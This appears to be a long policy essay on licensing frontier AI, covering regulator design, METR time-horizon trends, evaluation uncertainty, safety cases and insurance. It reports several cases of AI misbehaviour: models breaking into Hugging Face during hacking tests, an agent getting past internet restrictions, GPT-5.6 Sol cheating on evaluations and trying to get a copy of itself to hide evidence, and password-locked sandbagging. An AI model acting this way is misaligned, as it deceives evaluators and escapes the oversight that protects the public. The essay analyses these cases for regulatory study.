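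Open-weight models also have defensive uses. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company asked closed models for help, but the closed models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese GLM model instead. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, though a licensing authority could also provide that access by approving trusted users, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5.

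A government can still act before its own companies publish a model. Amazon released Ergo's parameters on 1 December, and a US licence could have required a safety review first. The White House's voluntary framework so far does not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Rules that covered only American models would not apply to Moonshot, which makes Kimi, or to France's Mistral. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that both companies recently published the parameters of new models.

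Open-weight models may become less common for commercial reasons. Training them is expensive, and many developers have no clear way to recover the cost. Meta published its Llama models but kept the newer Muse Spark closed, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model. But China's government supports several open-weight developers, so a regulator would be unwise to assume they will run out of money.

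### What makes a regulator effective

Even a strong control point is of little use if the regulator is too weak to close it. Davies and Smakman used interviews, workshops and earlier research to look for lessons in Britain's regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They did not study space, IVF or the internet, so their findings are a partly independent check on those cases.

They concluded that a regulator needs independence from both ministers and industry, legal powers, and enough money and expert staff. Underpaid officials may leave for the companies they supervise, which can bring the regulator too close to those companies. Charging companies for its work can give a regulator a steady income, but some interviewees said the fees give the companies leverage. ICANN's dependence on fees raises the same problem.

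Davies and Smakman also want regulators to concentrate on safety and reliability. Britain has told its medicines and finance regulators to support industry or competitiveness as well, and Davies and Smakman think this can weaken protection. They cite a finding that two-thirds of medicines approved through faster reviews do no better than the alternatives, and that these medicines have more safety problems. But patient groups also press for quick approval, so the finding is weak evidence against a duty to promote growth. The FAA's duty to promote spaceflight is a closer test, but its clean record on public injuries does not settle whether such a duty weakens protection either.

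The regulator, or another independent body, should decide how to measure safety. Companies can advise, but they should not assess their own safety. British medicines regulators publish the outcomes they want clinical trials to measure, such as how many cancer patients survive for a given period. By that standard, the scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could only be a starting point.

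Regulators still need to monitor products after approving them. Davies and Smakman report that companies missed the deadline for 47% of the follow-up requirements for a group of European cancer medicines. In Britain, an estimated 90% of harmful drug reactions go unreported. AI companies could be just as slow, and a user may not realise that a model caused a harm. Davies and Smakman want regulators to be able to demand information and investigate for themselves.

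They recommend several independent bodies that can check one another. In Britain, one agency decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, and another decides whether the NHS should pay for it. Dividing the decisions makes it harder for a company to win over the whole system, but if there are too many small regulators, they can fail to co-ordinate, as in finance.

People who are harmed also need somewhere to complain. Davies and Smakman suggest an ombudsman, an independent official who would help resolve complaints about AI or pass them to the right regulator. Officials would also learn from these complaints about harms that tests before release had missed.

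## Speed: can a licence keep up with AI development?

A regulator with expert staff and strong powers can still act too late. In the older cases, the wait for a binding rule ranged from less than three weeks to more than twelve years.

| Triggering event | Binding rule | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, the first satellite, October 1957 | Outer Space Treaty in force, October 1967 | 10 years |
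| Conestoga I, September 1982 | Commercial Space Launch Act, October 1984 | About 2 years and 2 months |
| Birth of Louise Brown, July 1978 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, November 1990 | 12 years and 3 months |
| High Court ruling on cloning, 15 November 2001 | Human Reproductive Cloning Act, 4 December 2001 | 19 days |

The difficulty of the science explains little of this variation. The cloning statute had a single purpose, and few MPs wanted to defend cloning babies. The 1990 Act had to settle how the law should treat embryos, on which MPs disagreed deeply. Congress acted fairly quickly on rockets partly because the companies wanted one licence instead of many approvals.

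A long wait also does less harm when there is little to govern. The space treaty took ten years, but there was hardly any private space industry in the meantime. Frontier AI already has hundreds of millions of users, so it matters how much the models change while officials deliberate.

### Measuring the speed of AI

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

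A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than the person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the person to a new hire or freelancer, since an employee who already knew the project would need less time.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) found almost the same rate for the whole period, but a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The 131-day figure, a little over four months, is a reasonable pace to use for planning.

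This rate of growth is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the figures for how long each task takes a human. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

The horizon also depends heavily on how often the model has to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The shorter figure is more useful to an employer who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

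A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, which is often not true of ordinary work. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on the tasks a computer could check. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

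The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses companies' records of their own research work to estimate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are more than 30 times longer.

Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust claims that AI can already do a week's work unsupervised, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as their abilities improved, which would hide some of the progress.

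Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

An index that rises steadily and a horizon that keeps doubling can describe the same progress. Naam notes that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about every four months.

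Neither measure has a unit that stays the same size across the scale, as a degree of temperature does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has such a unit. A regulator can therefore use these trends to plan how often it will need to revisit its rules, but not to predict when a model will become dangerous.

### Signs of acceleration

AI development may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current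 acceleration and saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year.

These estimates are uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

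Even a modest speed-up in AI development would matter to a regulator, because some of the models contributing to it are unreleased. An agency that examined only products on sale would learn about the speed-up months after the developer did.

### What changes during a review

If the horizon doubles every four months, a 30-day review lasts about a quarter of the doubling time, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.25, or about 1.19. The table applies the same calculation to longer delays, starting from a horizon of 10 hours, and adds METR's original seven-month doubling time for comparison.

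| Delay | Example | Horizon afterwards, doubling every 4 months | Horizon afterwards, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Hassabis's proposed review | 12 hours | 11 hours |
| 180 days | US launch licence | 28 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 years | Britain's IVF law | 78 million years | 1,800 years |

The last row shows that a legislature that took 12 years to pass a law could not sensibly describe in its first draft the models the law would eventually cover. The row is not a forecast. Nobody has a task that takes 78 million years, so the trend would have to break, or the measure lose its meaning, long before then.

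A 30-day review looks more manageable than a 180-day one. METR says its evaluations typically each take at least one or two weeks, including time to fix faulty tasks and check whether the model cheated. A regulator would have to run several kinds of test at once, but it could finish before the model was badly out of date. After 180 days, the developer might have a model in its laboratory with a time horizon nearly three times as long as that of the model awaiting approval.

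Short deadlines for regulators have their own risks. Salvador's *Certified Safe* notes that in 1938 Congress gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. If an AI regulator had to approve any model it could not prove dangerous within 30 days, developers would have little reason to make testing easy.

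### Longer tasks and greater danger

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover or how many jobs AI can displace. Suppose one model can complete a week-long reorganisation of a company's accounts but is poor at finding security flaws, while another can manage only two-hour tasks, one of which is breaking into a hospital's computers. The second model is more dangerous, even though its time horizon is much shorter.

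Reliability also matters less to some criminals than to businesses. A bank would not use a program that got half its payments wrong, but a thief who can attack a thousand companies needs only a few successes. How much harm a model causes depends on who can use it and how quickly companies fix their software.

Danger can increase suddenly even while the horizon grows smoothly. If a model can help with every step of making a weapon except one, learning that step may matter more than several doublings in its ability to write ordinary software. The horizon could also double several times without making such a weapon any easier to build. Regulators should therefore tie a licence's requirements to tests for particular dangerous abilities, and use the general trend only as a warning that those tests will soon need repeating.

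### A law that is old when it arrives

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added such rules before the Act passed in 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act.

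The delay had one advantage, since a quicker legislature might have passed the original text, which left out the models that now cause the most concern. But negotiators cannot count on a new technology appearing before they finish.

Even specialists struggle to predict what AI will be able to do a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, meaning that an AI would succeed about half the time at tasks that take people 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

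### A threshold that catches less each year

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, but better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer. Suppose these methods become three times as efficient every year, and a model with some dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train when the law takes effect.

| Years after the law begins | Calculations needed for the same ability | Above the threshold? |
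|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | No |

Within two years a developer could build an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Kimi K2.5 appears to have stayed below it already, despite scoring almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption also became outdated quickly, but in that case faster computers made the permitted encryption easier to break, whereas the AI models permitted below the threshold are becoming more capable.

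The threshold can also become too broad. Salvador estimated in 2024 that the computation used in training was growing more than fourfold a year. A company that started with a training run of 10²⁴ calculations and grew at this rate would cross the EU's threshold in less than two years, even if many companies sold similar models by then.

Lowering the threshold to match the gains in efficiency would solve only the first problem. After five years the threshold would have to be 243 times lower, at about 4 × 10²², and would cover many more companies and perhaps university laboratories. The regulator would no longer have only a few developers to watch. Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed a computing threshold as a first filter, advised regulators to refine it using other features of models.

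### A different model from the one approved

Further training or new tools can also change a model after its approval. The program that gives a model its tools and manages its work can affect its performance too. When METR ran the same tasks with two such programs, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with one and 78 minutes with the other. The gap is small compared with METR's margin of error, but o3's scores on individual tasks differed between the two programs by more than chance would easily explain.

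A rocket company must apply to the FAA before it makes a change that matters to safety. A similar rule for AI would need to define which changes matter, because developers constantly alter their models and the surrounding software. If every change required approval, a developer might have to wait to fix a dangerous fault. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, improved safety but also changed how the product behaved.

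A licence could let developers make urgent safety fixes at once and report them afterwards, while requiring new tests before they add major abilities. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend repeating the risk assessment when someone discovers important new information about a released model. Neither rule would help much with an open-weight model, because the people altering it may not hold a licence.

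### Rules that can change without a new law

Legislators can avoid some of these delays by letting ministers or a regulator fill in the details of a law, as the British Parliament did for mitochondrial donation. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission change the computing threshold without new legislation.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad duties, such as keeping models safe and secure, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. It also recommends that regulators and outside experts supervise developers closely in the meantime. This supervision is essential because a developer that interprets a vague duty for itself will probably choose a convenient meaning. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better from the start if developers could not cope with uncertainty.

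Performance standards last longer than technical instructions. The FAA's limit on expected casualties can apply to a rocket that nobody has designed yet, and an AI regulator could similarly limit how much help a model gives to an untrained attacker. That second limit would be useful only if testers could measure the help reliably.

A licence can also contain conditions that tighten as a model becomes more capable. For instance, if a model passed a specified hacking test, its developer might have to strengthen security before continuing to train it. The regulator would not need to predict when that would happen, because the test result would trigger the condition. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers should avoid large jumps between generations of models, which would give the regulator more chances to notice a problem.

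Expiry dates work better for licences than for statutes. If a licence lasts a year, the developer has to bring new evidence to keep it, but legislators may simply renew an expiring statute, as Congress has done with its ban on safety rules for space passengers.

Regulators could also save time by starting their work earlier. Under Salvador's scheme, the regulator and developer would agree on the requirements for release during training, and estimate the model's abilities at intermediate points. The final tests could then begin without months of argument over what to test. The regulator would need enough experts to follow several training runs at once.

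### Making the industry wait

A licensing authority does not have to work as fast as the industry, because if developers need approval before releasing a model, a slow review delays the release. A regulator that can only act after release has to catch up with a product people are already using.

How much a licence slows the industry depends on which stage needs permission. If the regulator took six months to approve each release, customers would get every model six months late. But developers could train the next model in the meantime, so after the first delay new models might reach the public as often as before, though they would still lag behind those inside the laboratory.

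A licence to train could slow development itself. Suppose a company normally produces a new model every six months, and the regulator makes it wait another six before training the next. If each model still brought the same improvement, producing one a year instead of two would lengthen a four-month doubling time to eight months. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep improving their methods while they waited.

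Licensing would delay useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. A hospital might wait months for a better diagnostic tool because the same model could also write malicious software. This delay is easier to justify for a few frontier models than for every AI product.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

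Two developers had already stopped some of their own work. In August, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced that month that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access.

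These pauses show that a developer can interrupt training when it sees a serious enough danger. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, whereas a rocket company has to follow the FAA's rules on flying again after an accident.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic had already begun when Amodei made his appeal. The appeal may still have been sincere, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. But the timing suggests that voluntary restraint will be weak while competition is strong, which is an argument for a limit that binds every leading developer.

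### Would rivals abroad wait?

Opponents of a slowdown reply that an American law would not bind developers in China. If the American lead is 93 days, as in Raschka's December count, a 30-day review would use up about a third of it and a 180-day review all of it.

That sum exaggerates the loss if the licence covers only release. The American developer would still have its new model and could keep improving it during the review, so it would lose sales more than knowledge. A long US-only halt to training would be much harder to defend on these grounds, because foreign laboratories could use the time to catch up.

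Fear of rivals also makes progress harder to supervise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had redacted METR's report partly because revealing what was driving the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A licensing authority could require developers to show it such evidence privately, much as rocket companies submit their designs to the FAA.

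## Uncertainty: licensing a model whose abilities its developer cannot state

Private access to a developer's evidence is useful only if the developer has evidence to share. A launch company can calculate how many people its rocket is likely to hurt, and an embryologist can count the days an embryo has developed. But a frontier model's developer may answer every question honestly and still be unable to tell a regulator what the model can do. This uncertainty continues after release, since users may find abilities that the testers missed.

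### Three answers for one model

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the time-horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

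| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method can be defended. A model that passes only by cheating has not shown that it can do the task, but finding the hidden answer is a skill that a criminal might value. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had given a range of only 75 to 350 minutes. Longer horizons are harder to measure partly because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so discarding some of them leaves little data.

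METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. That was a sensible judgement, but a regulator that needed an independent measurement would not have had one.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released.

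On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached it. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

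It is much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to prove that it has one, which takes only one success. When a model fails a test, the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools. For more than three weeks, OpenAI did not know the answer to the question about Astra that would matter most to a regulator.

After releasing Astra, OpenAI updated some of its tests of whether the model behaves as intended. On 22 September, it noted the change in Astra's system card, a document about the model's safety, and added the model's results on the updated tests (OpenAI, 2026). A regulator that had licensed Astra on the original results would have had to decide whether the new ones affected the licence.

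### When the test is the danger

The summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack. OpenAI says later testing indicates that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But testers often remove such safeguards to learn what a model can do without them. A rocket company clears the area under the flight path before a launch, and the AI companies thought they had taken an equivalent precaution before their tests.

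A test result is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it is under test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation it was taking, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that simply rewarded clean results might therefore approve the more dangerous of two models.

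A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. *Certified Safe* cites research in which a model imitated a weaker one unless the user entered a password. The regulator would need to confirm that the model it tested was the one the developer had trained, and that the model was showing its full ability.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Even if the model behaves normally, a run of clean results proves less than people might expect. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

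| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If there is one failure, it takes about 47,000. A developer can run that many automated tests quickly by using many computers at once. But if an expert had to spend an hour judging each result, 30,000 tests would take one person about 17 years.

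The tests must also be independent. A tester who writes 300 scenarios and runs 100 variations of each gets 30,000 results. But if all the variations of a scenario turn out the same way, the tester effectively has only 300 results, and the upper bound is 1 in 100.

Making the tests resemble real use is even harder. An attacker keeps trying different requests until one works, then reuses it and shares it with others. A low failure rate on ordinary requests is little help in estimating how long that search would take.

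After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the systems around a task instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence that Astra behaved better under those conditions. But OpenAI's announcement does not say how many tests it ran. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, and no number of tests would show how it behaves in situations they did not imitate.

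### A sum with a thousandfold gap

A regulator could try to calculate a model's expected harm as the FAA calculates a rocket's expected casualties. Suppose a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator thinks 100 people a year would try to use it for this, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000. It also thinks the model would save 10 lives a year by improving doctors' diagnoses.

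The expected number of deaths is 100 attempts, times the chance that the model makes an attempt succeed, times 10,000 deaths per successful attempt. Only that chance varies in the table.

| Chance that the model makes an attempt succeed | Expected deaths a year | Expected lives saved a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 | Approve |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | Approve |
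| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | Evenly balanced |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | Refuse |

The lowest and highest chances differ by a factor of 1,000, and the decision depends on which is closer to the truth. The regulator could not settle this by testing, because showing that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 realistic attempts at an attack. A gap this wide is plausible, since the top of METR's range for Sol was nearly 900 times the bottom when METR left out the cheating.

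Small probabilities can also decide whether a rocket gets a licence, but engineers can estimate them much more precisely by using past accidents and tests of individual parts. *Certified Safe* says it is hardly reasonable to expect similar precision for AI, because people have little experience of the harms, do not understand the models well and keep changing them. A regulator that insisted on a single figure would probably get one, but it would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever supplied it.

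### Where drug approval fits

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that new drugs were safe.

Ignorance was a reason to create that system. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Licensing might similarly lead AI developers to produce knowledge they now have little reason to look for. But the drug company could have run a toxicity test in 1937, whereas nobody yet has a reliable test for some of the dangers of AI.

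Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compared drug regulation with AI regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* quotes them on one way the drug approval model suits AI well. Drug companies make more money from new products than old ones, partly because patents expire, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next application. AI developers are in a similar position because newer models soon overtake their current ones.

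Drug approval's way of measuring risk fits frontier AI less well. Carpenter and Ezell say it belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". For example, the FDA's statisticians can often use decades of records to estimate how likely a drug is to damage the heart. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of setting standards as if future harms could not be much worse than past ones or very different from them.

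The 3/*n* rule also applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the drug could still cause a stroke in 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators can accept this because doctors may notice the first cases and stop prescribing the drug, but noticing the first failure doesn't help if that failure is a catastrophe.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval works best when AI has a particular use, because officials can then measure whether it helps or harms patients, for instance. The institute doubts that anyone could identify in advance every harm the underlying general-purpose model might cause. It suggests that how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system may be a better guide for such models.

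### Too much for one regulator?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a related objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wrote it after Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. He accepts that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work, but he doubts that one licensing body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also fears that the industry and opponents of AI would put pressure on that body. He calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology".

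The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects similar problems and thinks some already appeared in the government's handling of models in the summer of 2026. It complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

The order against Anthropic in June supports Ball's worry about power, but it is a poor argument against a licensing law, because officials shut down two models without one. A statute that set out the test, required written reasons and allowed an appeal would have given them less freedom. Ball's point about breadth is harder to answer, because a fair procedure does not give officials expertise in everything from computer security to virology.

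### Licensing by named hazard

A law could reduce the breadth of the job by listing the dangers that the regulator must consider. The aviation-style scheme that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would do this. The Decoder reports that he wanted compulsory tests in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other dangers

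A regulator with this list would not have to decide whether a model gives good legal advice or treats job applicants fairly. It would need four teams of specialists, which is difficult but not absurd. It would also have less power than the body Ball fears, because it could not refuse a licence over a model's political opinions.

Amodei's list is useful only if it includes the next serious danger. In December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities nobody had considered in advance, and that any fixed list of what it will do starts from a bad premise. He was writing as American agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Breaking encryption would count as a cybersecurity risk, so the list might cover it, but testing whether a model can find flaws in a browser would not detect that ability. The regulator would need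 the power to add tests quickly, and probably to add hazards too, subject to a vote by the legislature.

### Separate licences for development and release

The main argument for licensing development as well as release is that the summer's break-ins happened before any release. In a proposal published on 30 November, Amodei asked for risk assessments before developers train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

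A regulator has to decide on a development licence before the model exists, when the developer knows least about it. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the developer would have to predict how the model's abilities would grow during training. The prediction might well be wrong, but the regulator could learn from the error. If a half-trained model turned out much better at hacking than predicted, the regulator would have good reason to stop training until someone could explain the difference.

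This works only if abilities grow gradually enough for the regulator to notice between checks, and if the regulator knows which models a developer is using. A company could secretly let its own engineers use a new model. *Certified Safe* considers such use hard to detect and recommends protecting employees who report it.

### Staged release

Developers already release some models in stages. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and then to extend access to more people working in computer defence. A licence could make each stage depend on the results of the one before.

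Early users can provide evidence on a scale that testers cannot easily match. If 1,000 approved users each gave a model 100 tasks a day, they would complete 100,000 tasks in one day. If none failed, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000, as long as the tasks were independent and someone would have noticed any failure.

However, approved users are the wrong sample for studying misuse, because officials choose them for being trustworthy. A staged release can reveal that a model deletes files by accident, but is much less likely to show what a terrorist could do with the model. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model if the first stage goes badly, so the developer could not publish the parameters.

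### Safety cases

A regulator could ask for a safety case instead of prescribing tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer would have to explain why its tests support its conclusion. Schuett and colleagues give this approach some support. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules for them, and that developers are best placed to invent better practices.

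*Certified Safe* describes a method in which the developer divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives each a probability and combines them. Suppose a dangerous request causes harm only if four things happen: the model can help, it fails to refuse, a classifier fails to block the answer, and staff fail to notice in time. If each has a 1 in 10 chance and they are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000.

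But suppose that any trick that gets past the model's refusal also gets past the classifier. The chance of harm would then be 1 in 1,000, even though none of the individual estimates has changed. A developer can easily overlook a connection like this, and a calculation that looks reliable may hide it.

Some of the individual figures are not reassuring either. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about 1 request in 12, so a safety case for it would have to rely heavily on its other protections.

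Aircraft makers face a similar task, but they have a much better list of what can go wrong. For example, US rules require that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit in an emergency if the pilots collapse. Thousands of such requirements have accumulated over decades of flying. An AI developer could write an excellent argument about every danger it knew of and still miss a serious one.

*Certified Safe* also describes another option, which is to require developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, provided that it is not clearly unacceptable to begin with. This avoids the need for an exact figure, but it would not help the regulator in the biological-weapon example, who cannot tell whether the model's risk is acceptable.

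### Outside evaluators

Ball would prefer a network of private organisations, including METR, to inspect the largest developers and check that their safeguards match their claims. These organisations could recruit specialists more easily than a government agency, and no single body would hold all the power. But an evaluator without legal authority depends on the developer's goodwill.

METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it did not change any conclusion as a result. But OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

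Amodei's November proposal would go further by requiring tests run by government agencies or licensed outside testers, and by placing evaluators inside the companies with much the same access as employees. That access matters because, according to METR, an ordinary pre-release test cannot show whether a model is learning to evade the developer's monitoring.

Access would let evaluators discover what a developer is hiding, but the developer may not understand its own model. Making a licence depend on evaluators finding no sign of bad behaviour could also make matters worse, by encouraging developers to train models to hide it. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol to make its written reasoning look acceptable, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Licensing rules should therefore credit developers for finding and reporting a problem, even when that delays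 the release.

### Compulsory insurance

Rocket companies must carry insurance, and governments could require the same of AI developers. An insurer that might pay for a disaster has a reason to examine the developer's precautions and charge more if they are poor. The AI Now Institute points out that health insurers provide a second check on medicines, because they can refuse to pay for a drug the FDA has approved.

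The insurer would face the same uncertainty as the regulator. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and the chance of one each year is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A yearly premium that only covered the expected loss would be between $10,000 and $10 million. A cautious insurer might refuse to offer cover. If the law required insurance, that refusal would keep the model off the market, and the insurer would in effect be making the licensing decision.

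Insurance would be easier to buy if the government agreed to pay part of the largest claims, as it may for rocket launches. But taxpayers would then bear the worst losses, and developers would have less reason to prevent them.

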